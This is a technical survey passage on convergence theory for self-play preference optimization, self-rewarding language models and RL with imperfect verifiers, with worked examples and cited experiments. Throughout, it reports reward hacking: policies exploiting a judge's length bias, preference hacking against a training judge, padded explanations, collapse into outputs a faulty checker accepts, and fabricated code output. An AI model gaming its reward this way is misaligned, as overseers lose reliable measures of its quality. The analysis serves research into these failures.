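Write P_judge for the judge's preference probabilities and P_true for the correct ones, such as those of the people the model is meant to serve. Suppose that the two differ by at most ε for every pair of answers. Let π* be an equilibrium policy for the judge. Then for any rival π:

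P_true(π* ≻ π) ≥ P_judge(π* ≻ π) − ε ≥ ½ − ε

The first inequality holds because both win rates average over the same pairs of answers and differ by at most ε on each pair. The second holds because π* wins at least half of its comparisons according to the judge. If training stops at a duality gap of δ, the guarantee falls by a further δ/2.

With ε = 0.05, people prefer the policy's output in at least 45% of comparisons against any rival. This holds even if the judge puts close pairs in the wrong order, such as by giving 48% where the true probability is 52%. The bound cannot be improved in general. If people prefer A to B with probability ½ + ε and the judge gives ½, then always answering B is an equilibrium under the judge, but people prefer B to A with probability only ½ − ε.

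This result needs a uniform error bound, and the G, F and X game shows why. Suppose people prefer G to F with probability 0.8, G to X with probability 0.9 and F to X with probability 0.7. The judge is exactly right about G and F but wrongly prefers X to both. It still orders 92.5% of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting policy correctly, because that share consists of G and F. But its largest error, on G and X, is 0.5, so the guaranteed win rate is zero. The equilibrium is to give X every time, although people prefer X to G in only 10% of comparisons.

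The exact update with η = 1 produces the following policies. The last two columns give each policy's win rate against the starting policy.

| Round | G | F | X | Win rate, judge | Win rate, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 79% | 18% | 3% | 59% | 59% |
| 13 | 91% | 2% | 7% | 64% | 62% |
| 20 | 87% | 0.3% | 12% | 64% | 60% |
| 40 | 49% | under 0.1% | 51% | 62% | 43% |
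| 60 | 12% | under 0.1% | 88% | 60% | 26% |
| 80 | 2% | under 0.1% | 98% | 60% | 21% |

G does well at first because the policy often gives F, which G beats easily. G gains on X as long as F makes up more than a third of the answers. Once F has almost disappeared, most opponents are G, so G usually ties and X usually wins.

According to the judge, every policy in this sequence beats the one before it, because each update moves probability towards answers with higher win rates. But the true win rate against the starting policy peaks after about 12 rounds and then falls. Averaging the policies only delays the problem, since the average of the first 80 gives X about half the time, and X's share continues to rise with more rounds.

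Higher accuracy on the starting policy's answers would not prevent this. If X started at one in a million and G and F split the rest equally, the judge would order 99.9996% of sampled pairs correctly. The equilibrium would still be X, and X would overtake G about 100 rounds later.

A strong enough KL penalty can prevent it. With the starting policy as the reference, the equilibrium of the penalized game gives X 8% of the time at β = 0.1, 52% at β = 0.03 and 99.8% at β = 0.01. The penalty also lowers the guaranteed win rate against a rival π to ½ − ε − β · KL(π, π_ref), so a rival far from the reference model may win much more often.

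These calculations assume that every answer's exact win rate is known. In practice, a policy learns only about answers that it samples, so it might never come across a one-in-a-million X, or an equally rare good answer. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a game in which a standard iterative method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β. By their formula, at β = 0.01 the method still has at least an even chance of being far from equilibrium after about nine billion samples. They propose training a separate policy to search for opponents the method has rarely tested. Their analysis assumes that the judge's random verdicts follow the true preference probabilities. If they did not, better exploration would also find X sooner.

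### The judges in the experiments

The SPPO experiments used PairRM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters that reads a prompt and two answers and estimates which answer is better. Wu and colleagues did not measure PairRM's accuracy in their main experiments. They cite benchmarks where it beat most reward models based on language models and performed about as well as some larger ones, and they refer readers to its web page for details.

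Their results do reveal a systematic error in the judge, PairRM. They also used it to train a model with identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO. PairRM preferred each new IPO model to the one before, and preferred the third IPO model to the third SPPO model. But in GPT-4's comparisons with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for length, IPO's win rate fell from 23.8% to 21.1% to 20.1% over the three rounds, while SPPO's third model reached 28.5%. The average length of IPO's answers grew from about 1,700 characters to 2,800. Wu and colleagues think that IPO exploited a preference for long answers in PairRM.

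SPPO did better. Its length-corrected win rate rose in every round, from 17.1% before training, and choosing the best of 16 answers with PairRM raised it to 32.1%. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that training had not over-optimized against PairRM. That seems reasonable for three rounds, although the win rates were judged by another language model. On six tests with known answers, the average score rose from 65.7 to 66.8 after two rounds and then fell to 66.4.

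A follow-up paper, *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also found that PairRM often gave a strong preference between two answers that a separate model rated as nearly identical in meaning. SPPO treats these preferences as exact targets, so training can exaggerate trivial differences. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained with SPPO, scored 31.0 on a benchmark of difficult requests after the first round and 29.8 after the third.

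Chen and colleagues move the judge's probability towards one half when the answers are similar. If PairRM gives 0.9 and the similarity is 0.95, the training target becomes 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.52. They also train the policy to keep its internal representations of the two answers apart. With both changes, the score on the same benchmark rose from 30.0 to 31.5 over three rounds.

This test compares the judge's confidence with similarity and does not measure its accuracy. Two nearly identical proofs may differ by one sign that makes one of them wrong, and the judge would then be right to strongly prefer the other. The adjustment also turns some verdicts into ties but never reverses one. In the G, F and X game, X would remain the equilibrium unless the similarity measure treated it as identical to G or F. Chen and colleagues prove convergence for the game with adjusted probabilities, again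 for the average policy, but do not bound how far those probabilities can be from the truth.

Munos and colleagues measured 78% agreement between their judge and human raters. They used summary comparisons in which the raters were confident, so agreement may be lower on closer pairs. ε can't be determined from this kind of agreement, because it measures only which answer the judge prefers and covers a fixed set of answers.

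They also compared the trained policies using two judges. The self-play policy beat an RLHF policy 74% of the time under the judge used in training, with an adjustment for the KL penalty, but 49% of the time under PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model not used in training. The best Nash-MD policy's win rate fell from 77% to 60%, so it kept part of its advantage. The figures are not strictly comparable because of the adjustment, and the RLHF policy was trained on a separate reward model. Still, the large drop suggests that some of the gains were specific to the training judge.

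Another policy in that study was trained only to beat the starting model. PaLM 2 preferred its summaries to the starting model's 94% of the time, but to the RLHF policy's only 15%. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which a policy adapts too closely to the judge and to one fixed opponent.

Using several judges might reduce dependence on the errors of one, but convergence theory does not yet cover this case. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, let a policy compete against many opponents at once. They prove that the average policy converges when all the players share one preference oracle. Their version with different judges performed well in experiments but has no such guarantee.

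### SPIN: human answers in place of a judge

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no preference judge. It uses prompts with answers written by people. In each round, the previous version of the model answers each prompt, and a DPO-style update treats the human answer as preferred and the model's answer as rejected. Training reaches its target if the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, because the two groups then don't differ on average.

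*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this as a game between a policy and a reward function. The reward function is optimized to score human answers above the model's, and the policy is optimized to score highly. SPIN computes the reward from the model's own probabilities, so one network serves as both policy and reward function. The convergence analysis concerns the average over rounds and assumes the model can represent the human distribution exactly.

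The guarantee is therefore that the ideal SPIN policy imitates human answers. If people wrote G for 60% of similar prompts, F for 38% and X for 2%, the policy would give the answers in those proportions. X would not become the dominant answer as it does with the faulty judge, but G would not replace F either. The policy would also repeat people's consistent mistakes about as often as people make them.

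SPIN's updates still rely on the judgment that the human answer is better than the model's. Li and colleagues point out that on some prompts the two may be equally good, or the human answer may be partly worse. The training signal is then ambiguous or wrong, and the implied reward may overfit to it because SPIN doesn't limit the reward's size. They propose a variant that keeps the reward within fixed bounds, which should make training more stable. The target is still the human data, so where the model has learned to write better answers than people did, further training pulls it back towards the human answers.

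## Models that reward themselves

SPIN trains a model to imitate human answers, so it cannot make the model better than those answers. Self-rewarding training is meant to remove that limit by having the model judge its own answers. The same network is both policy and judge, so the judge changes whenever the policy does. The best-developed convergence theorem for this loop guarantees that the model becomes confident in its most likely answers, whether or not they are right.

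### Three rounds on Llama 2 70B

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, introduced the method with an experiment on Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The first round was ordinary fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, the researchers had a fine-tuned model score answers that people had already ranked, and kept its evaluations only if the scores matched the human ranking. The second and third rounds worked as follows:

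1. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt.
2. It graded each answer from 0 to 5 against a list of criteria, three times over, and the three grades were averaged.
3. The best- and worst-graded answers formed a pair, and DPO trained the model on these pairs (3,964 in the second round and 6,942 in the third).

The model therefore judged its own answers in only two of the three rounds. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% after the first round to 15.4% after the second and 20.4% after the third. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which may explain part of the gain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the same rounds.

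Unusually, Yuan and colleagues also tracked the accuracy of the judge. The baseline, a model fine-tuned without grading examples, ranked pairs of answers the same way people did 65.1% of the time. Agreement rose to 78.7% after the first round, which added human-ranked examples, and then to 80.4% and 81.7% over two self-judged rounds. Most of the improvement therefore came from the human-ranked examples. The test used human-written answers, so it doesn't measure how well the model ranked its own, which changed from round to round. Agreement also depended on the wording of the grading instructions, and with a different set the baseline agreed with people only 26.6% of the time.

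Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off, but they proved nothing about the loop. They also left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own grading.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, set out to supply the missing theory. They use a simpler judge, which rewards an answer with the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

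r_t(y) = log π_t(y)

The "optimal" answer, written y*_t, is the one the current model is most likely to give. This reward always scores a rare answer low, whereas a model that grades answers, like the judge in the Llama experiment, can give top marks to one it would rarely write. Fu and colleagues defend their choice by citing work in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

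Their main quantity is the policy condition number:

κ_t = average over prompts of 1/π_t(y*_t)

If the model gives its most likely answer half the time on every prompt, κ is 2. The lowest possible value is 1, for a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. κ can be very large for long answers. If each token in the most likely answer has at most a 90% chance, a 200-token answer has a probability of at most 0.9²⁰⁰, and κ is at least 1.4 billion.

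The first theorem concerns a single round. Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the updated model gives its own top answer at most half the time. They show that for any self-rewarding algorithm, there are problems on which the share of failures is at least of order √(κ₀ · log|Π| / n), where κ₀ describes the starting model, n is the number of sampled pairs of answers, and |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. A single round is therefore unreliable unless n is much larger than κ₀.

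The threshold of one half matters for greedy decoding, which builds an answer by always choosing the most likely next word. Greedy decoding always finds an answer with a probability above one half, but it can miss the most likely answer if its probability is lower. Suppose a model starts with "A" 60% of the time, followed by one of two equally likely endings, and with "B" 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. The B answer is the most likely at 40%, but greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with a probability of 30%.

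The second theorem covers T rounds. The share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer with a probability of at most 1 − δ is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order:

1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The constant c is the lowest probability that any of the models gives its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and the runner-up. The proof also assumes that the best policy for each round is among the models that training can produce. The bound shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. The second term in the brackets, which contains κ₀, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model.

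The formula supports much less than that, because extra rounds can at best halve the bound. Since c covers the starting model as well as the later ones, κ₀ can't be greater than 1/c, so the fading term is never larger than the fixed term. With c = 0.4, κ₀ = 2.5, γ = 0.134, δ = 0.5 and n = 10,000, and ignoring the omitted factors, the bound falls from 47% after one round to 24% after three, and then barely changes. A poor starting model also has a small c, which keeps the fixed term large however long training runs. Leaving the starting model out of c would avoid this, but the theorem would then assume some of the confidence in the later models that it is meant to establish.

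### A wrong answer that keeps gaining

Neither theorem depends on which answers are correct. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" on every answer would leave κ, c, γ and the bound unchanged. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but they also present the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. A small example shows that it isn't one.

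In each round, their objective is the average reward minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the current model. The derivation used earlier for RLHF gives the best policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(β · log π_t(y)) = π_t(y)^(1+β)

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the model starts with a wrong answer at 40%, the right answer at 35% and another wrong answer at 25%.

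| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 2.50 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 35.5% | 18.1% | 2.16 |
| 2 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 8.8% | 1.74 |
| 3 | 73.2% | 25.1% | 1.7% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 89.4% | 10.6% | under 0.1% | 1.12 |
| 5 | 98.6% | 1.4% | under 0.1% | 1.01 |

The right answer's probability rises slightly in the first round, as the least likely answer loses probability, and then falls towards zero. The condition number improves in every round. Squaring never changes the order of the answers, so the most likely answer at the start ends up with nearly all the probability.

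The paper is inconsistent about β. The KL penalty has weight 1/β in the objective above, but weight β in the training loss, the proof and earlier sections. With weight β, the best policy is proportional to π_t(y)^(1+1/β). The two versions agree at β = 1 but differ sharply at the values the theorem requires, which are at most of order 1/√n, or about 0.01 for n = 10,000. At β = 0.01, one round under the printed objective would raise the probability of the leading wrong answer from 40% to only 40.07%. Under the proof's version, the exponent is 101, and one exact round would cut the probability of the right answer from 35% to about one in a million. The proof's version seems to be the intended one, so the example with β = 1 shows a slower change than the theorem describes.

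The same process helps when the right answer is already the model's most common one. Suppose there are 100 prompts. On 70 of them the right answer is the most common, with a 40% share, and on the other 30 it has a 35% share but a wrong answer is more common. A randomly drawn answer is right 38.5% of the time before training and 70% of the time once training has converged. The starting model determines the 70%, which is the share of prompts where the right answer was already the most common. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats every loop of this kind as a bet that some signal can replace human judgment, and adds that "the loop's ceiling is exactly the quality of that substitute".

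### When models judge better than they answer

The best defence of self-rewarding is that a model may be able to recognize good answers that it seldom produces. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) build a theory on this idea in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Training a model on its own output can't create information it doesn't already contain, but it can make existing knowledge easier to access, because finding the best answer may take far more computation than checking one. Huang and colleagues call this process sharpening, which means shifting a model towards the answers that score highest under some reward computed from the model itself.

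One method draws N answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest self-reward and fine-tunes the model on it. This provably yields a sharpened model if the starting model gives its highest-reward answers often enough. The condition is demanding, since an answer with a probability of 1% has only a 39% chance of appearing in 50 draws.

Most of the theory uses log-probability as the self-reward, as Fu and colleagues later did. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the "tacit assumption" that the most likely answer is useful, and they tested it. Across seven models and six tasks, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat greedy decoding. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one small model's correct answers tended to have noticeably higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. These results are evidence of a correlation, so a wrong answer could still be the most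 probable one on many prompts.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the advantage of judging over answering directly. Their generation–verification gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after it has filtered them with its own judgments, minus the accuracy before. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are right, and the model accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. It keeps 32 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 40% to 51.6% and the gap is 11.6 points. In general:

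gap = p · (1 − p) · J / a

Here p is the accuracy before filtering, J is Youden's index, and a is the share of answers accepted. The gap is positive only if J is positive, so self-rewarding needs a judge that is better than chance on the model's own answers.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem on two mathematics benchmarks and had each model judge its own. Their results put clear limits on the defence:

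- For small models, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the gap was zero or negative under nearly every method of judging, although these models did solve some problems.
- Medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap if they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Some medium-sized ones had none if they only labelled answers correct or incorrect.
- With some methods of judging, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computation used in pre-training.
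- Most models showed no gain on tasks that depended on looking up facts or that exceeded their reasoning ability.
- When the researchers repeated the loop, the gap shrank to zero within a handful of rounds, whatever the model's size, and the answers became less diverse.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the trend with computation suggests that current ones have more to gain. The last finding is less likely to change with newer models, because each round removes mistakes that the judge can recognize and leaves a growing share that it accepts. A positive gap at the start therefore doesn't justify an unlimited number of rounds.

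### Agreement with an earlier self

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, warn that self-rewarding offers "no guarantee of accuracy" in its rankings, but they prove that a version of it converges. The model labels pairs of its own answers using the scores implied by DPO, then trains on those labels. Both steps minimize the same loss. The labels that minimize it are those that match the model's current scores, so convergence again means that the model has become consistent with its own labels.

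In their experiments, a Llama 2 model of about 7 billion parameters averaged 49.4% accuracy on five tests before self-rewarding, 48.0% after one round and 40.1% after two. When an external reward model, helped by the tests' answer labels, ranked the answers instead, accuracy rose to 59.4%. The training loop was otherwise the same, which suggests that the judge caused the decline. This fits the finding by Song and colleagues that a model of this size and family could hardly judge its own answers. A Llama 3 model of similar size started at 80.2% and stayed within one percentage point of that.

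To reduce the damage, CREAM compares the current model's ranking of five answers with the previous model's ranking. When the two disagree, training relies less on the labels. After two rounds, Llama 2 reached 50.5% and Llama 3 reached 83.4%, which is higher than Llama 3's final 82.1% with the external judge.

The remedy works on random error, such as a near tie that the model decides differently each time, but it can't detect systematic error. In the three-answer example, every version of the model ranks the answers in the same order, so consistency would be perfect even as the right answer disappeared. Wang and colleagues report that ranking accuracy reached at most about 70% even with CREAM.

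### Letting ground truth back in

The guarantee changes if something outside the model decides which answers to keep. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which the model answers questions, an external reward filters the answers, and the model trains on those that pass. In the example above, a correct filter would discard both wrong answers, and one ideal round of training would raise the right answer's share from 35% to 100%.

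Real training has limited data, and their theorem allows for this. If a model's accuracy is x, then its accuracy after the next round is, in simplified form, at least:

F(x) = 1 − A/√x

The constant A shrinks like 1/√n as the number of questions n grows. The square root of x appears because more of a better model's answers pass the filter, which gives it more training data. With A = 0.2, a model that starts at 30% accuracy is guaranteed 63% after one round, 75% after two and 77% after three, and the guarantee then stops rising. A model that starts at 4% is guaranteed nothing, because too few of its answers pass. The guarantee rises only for starting accuracies within a certain range, which widens as n grows.

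Like the theorems in earlier sections, this one is about the reward, but here the reward comes from outside the model and can be actual correctness. If the filter is accurate, this guarantee is more useful than one about the model's confidence. The next section covers external checkers that make mistakes.

An alternative is to keep the self-made reward but use human labels to decide when to stop. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSE*, use this approach to train a judge. The model marks an answer against a list of criteria, and an up-to-date copy of the same model scores the reasoning behind those marks from 0 to 4. That score is the only reward. Separately, the researchers track the model on 100 prompts with human-verified labels and calculate:

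V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

In this formula, A is the judge's accuracy and e is the average error of the copy's scores, as a fraction of the scale. The error counts double because training compares pairs of scores, and both scores can be wrong.

For a model with 9 billion parameters, V peaked at 0.742 around step 130 of 200. By then, the judge's accuracy on the monitored criteria, which were chosen to be hard, had risen from 60.8% to 73.7%. It reached 75.9% by the end, so someone who watched only that number would have kept training. But accuracy on the full set of criteria rose from 92.1% to 95.3% and then fell to 89.7%, and accuracy on a separate medical benchmark rose from 82.5% to 85.9% and then fell to 82.9%.

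The model also exploited itself in an early design of the experiment, in which the copy answered YES or NO, the same format the judge used. Training made YES more common in both roles, and the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 73%. With the 0-to-4 score, reward and accuracy rose together.

RecurSE has no convergence theorem, and its monitor is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.685 to 0.797 for the peak value of V. The peak implies that even at the best stopping point, the copy's scores were off by about a quarter of the scale on average. However, RecurSE does measure the judge's accuracy during training, which the theorem by Fu and colleagues does not require.

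Ground truth can also enter through the training data. A self-consuming loop trains a model on output from its earlier versions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which users pick their preferred outputs, the model trains on them, and the users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. As in self-rewarding, the model shapes its own judge. The paper proves that if all the training data comes from the loop, an output with a large enough initial advantage takes over completely. If each round includes enough data from a fixed outside source, the loop instead converges to the same equilibrium from any starting point.

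The amount of outside data needed can be a sharp threshold. In the three-answer example, if correct answers from outside replace 5% of each round's training data, the leading wrong answer still wins and settles at about 95%. If they replace 10%, the right answer edges ahead in the first round and eventually takes over. So little outside data is enough here only because the right answer started just five points behind.

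## Reinforcement learning with an error-prone checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checker compares a model's final answer with a reference or runs its program against tests. Checkers make mistakes, but *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves that wrong answers still die out if the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, that is, if Youden's index J is above zero. The proof assumes that the checker treats all wrong answers alike. If the checker favors even one rare kind, the result can reverse.

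### An equation for the share of wrong answers

GRPO adjusts each answer's score relative to the rest of its group. Rad and colleagues first consider a single prompt with two kinds of answer, right and wrong. The share of wrong answers, p, depends on a logit z through p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Their equation for p follows in four steps:

1. If TPR and FPR are the checker's true and false positive rates, the average score is q = TPR · (1 − p) + FPR · p, with standard deviation σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).
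2. After GRPO's adjustment, right answers score (TPR − q)/σ(p) on average and wrong ones score (FPR − q)/σ(p). The gap between them is J/σ(p).
3. Each answer moves z by its adjusted score times the slope of its log-probability, which is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a right one. On average, z falls at a rate of η · p(1 − p) · J/σ(p), where η is the learning rate.
4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

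Together these give:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

Suppose half the answers are wrong, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then J is 0.7 and σ is about 0.5, so p falls at a rate of 0.088η, compared with 0.125η with a perfect checker.

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns.
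- If J is zero, p has no tendency to move.
- If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and the model unlearns what it knew.

A prompt that the model never answers correctly stays at p = 1 whatever the value of J, because training has no right answers to reinforce.

### The test on Python tasks

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit tests as ground truth and flipped verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The table gives the model's accuracy on 594 other problems, which was about 12.8% before training.

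| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Accuracy rose throughout training for every J above zero, and faster at higher values. It barely changed at J = 0 and collapsed at J = −0.1. These results are good evidence for the predicted boundary at J = 0 when the checker's errors are random.

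The two settings with J = 0.3 gave different results, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more damage than false negatives. They connect this to their formulas for late training, but by those formulas the checker without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse here. The difference in σ(p) explains the results better. When 87% of answers are wrong, the checker without false positives has a much smaller σ, so the equation predicts learning more than twice as fast with it.

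The advantage may not be general. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the false positive and false negative rates separately. The best test score was 0.896 with 5% false positives and 50% false negatives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. They generally ran each setting only once, and they caution against inferring a general preference from such differences.

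### Does noise change only the speed?

In Rad and colleagues' theory, noise slows learning without changing its end point as long as J is positive. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed.

The paper's equation implies that the delay grows as training proceeds. With a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, cutting wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes 1.5 times as long as with a perfect checker. Reaching 1% takes 2.6 times as long, and reaching 0.01% takes more than 20 times as long. A perfect checker's scores become nearly uniform as errors vanish, so their standard deviation, σ, shrinks, and dividing by it amplifies the remaining signal. A checker that rejects a tenth of right answers keeps σ near 0.3, so the last errors fade slowly.

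*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction on two smaller Qwen models, using school mathematics problems with injected noise. The gap in accuracy persisted even when computation increased substantially. However, the extra computation went into more answers per prompt, and the experiment stopped after two passes through the data, so a much longer run might still close the gap. Rad and colleagues say they remain agnostic about where the curves would end.

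With a KL penalty, noise does change the end point, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge. Training settles where the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and a noisier checker weakens the reward's effect. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that the final accuracy is strictly lower with noise. In its formula, a model that starts at 50% correct and trains with β = 2 settles at 76% with a perfect checker and 68% with the 90% and 20% checker, and more training doesn't raise these figures.

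### A rare wrong answer that the checker prefers

Rad and colleagues also analyze prompts with many kinds of right and wrong answer, but they assume the checker accepts every wrong kind at the same rate. Suppose instead that it accepts correct answers 90% of the time, ordinary wrong answers 20% of the time and one rare kind of wrong answer 98% of the time. At the start, the three kinds make up 50%, 49.5% and 0.5% of answers. The average false positive rate is 20.8%, so J is 0.69, and the equation for p predicts that wrong answers will disappear.

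Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, can follow the three kinds separately:

dx_i/dt = x_i · (a_i − ā)

Here x_i is the share of answers of kind i, a_i is the rate at which the checker accepts them, and ā is the average acceptance rate. A kind's share grows if the checker accepts it more often than average. Over time t, the ratio x_i/x_j changes by a factor of exp((a_i − a_j)t), as in the multiplicative updates used for self-play.

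| Time | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Rare wrong | Acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 55.4% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 95.7% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 88.1% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 97.7% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 90.1% | −0.05 |
| 20 | 95.3% | under 0.1% | 4.7% | 90.4% | −0.08 |
| 40 | 80.3% | under 0.1% | 19.7% | 91.6% | −0.08 |
| 60 | 45.1% | under 0.1% | 54.9% | 94.4% | −0.08 |
| 100 | 3.2% | under 0.1% | 96.8% | 97.7% | −0.08 |

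J falls because training removes the mistakes that the checker can recognize, as in self-rewarding. By time 10, nearly all the remaining mistakes are of the rare kind, which the checker accepts more often than correct answers. The share of correct answers peaks at 97.8% when J crosses zero, and then declines. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so anyone who measured J only before training and then watched the reward would miss the decline.

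How soon this happens depends on the update rule. Rad and colleagues obtain replicator dynamics for updates with a KL penalty towards the current policy. Their equation for plain GRPO weights the growth of each kind of answer by its share a second time, which holds back rare kinds. There, the rare kind first shrinks to less than 0.01% of answers and takes about 3,000 times as long to overtake the correct ones. No real run would last that long, so a preferred error is most dangerous if it is already fairly common or if the model can easily learn to produce it.

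### Experiments with systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues tested this kind of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, one with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. With a correct checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random checker errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy in one experiment stalled at 64%, and when the word was "python", it fell to 0.6%.

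The difference came from what else the model learned along with each word. Answers that began with "Certainly" still contained mostly correct working. With "python", the model wrote code-like text and then made up the code's output. In further runs that used three-token phrases as triggers, common phrases that went with wrong answers caused collapse, while rarer ones tended to fade. This fits the slower version of the rare-kind example.

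The checker's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted wrong answers close to the true value on either side produced a plateau. One that accepted them on only one side led to worse results, even though it made fewer errors at the start.

False negatives did less harm because the model could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and still improved at arithmetic.

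A model can also drift towards errors that the checker accepts no more often than correct answers. In replicator dynamics, two kinds of answer with equal acceptance rates keep the same ratio, but in a neural network they share parameters, so reinforcing one can also change how likely the other is. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that accepted errors gain on correct answers if the updates that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct answers. As their share grows, accepted errors also get more weight in the next update.

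Moya and colleagues tested a small language model on replacing digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. The initial training examples were 30% correct answers, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers. For that mixture, J is about 0.57, well inside the learning regime. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

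Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, compared several faulty checkers with an exact measure of the truth. They trained a model to explain decisions made by access-control rules, for which a program can compute which facts determined each decision. One checker tested only whether the facts the model cited were enough to settle the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when three mattered. The checker's score ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

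Random misreadings of the cited facts only weakened the training signal. An audit before training, together with a short pilot run, predicted which type of failure each checker would cause. The damage recurred in repeat experiments, but its size varied too much to predict.

Similar failures occur with judges that nobody designed to be faulty. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted generic openings, after which 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

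Random error can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi report that one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, close to its 76% without noise. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was 0.4.

### Error rates of real checkers

Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format, while language models used as judges more often accept wrong ones. The first two rows below come from Gupta and Joshi's survey. The rest come from El Mansouri and colleagues, who converted learned reward models' scores into accept-or-reject verdicts.

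| Checker | Task | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | Competition mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | School mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 53.0% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

All five have a positive J, so Rad and colleagues' theorem would predict success for each. But accuracy can differ widely between tasks and types of answer, which an average doesn't show. Rule-based checkers recognize 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct answers when they were written differently.

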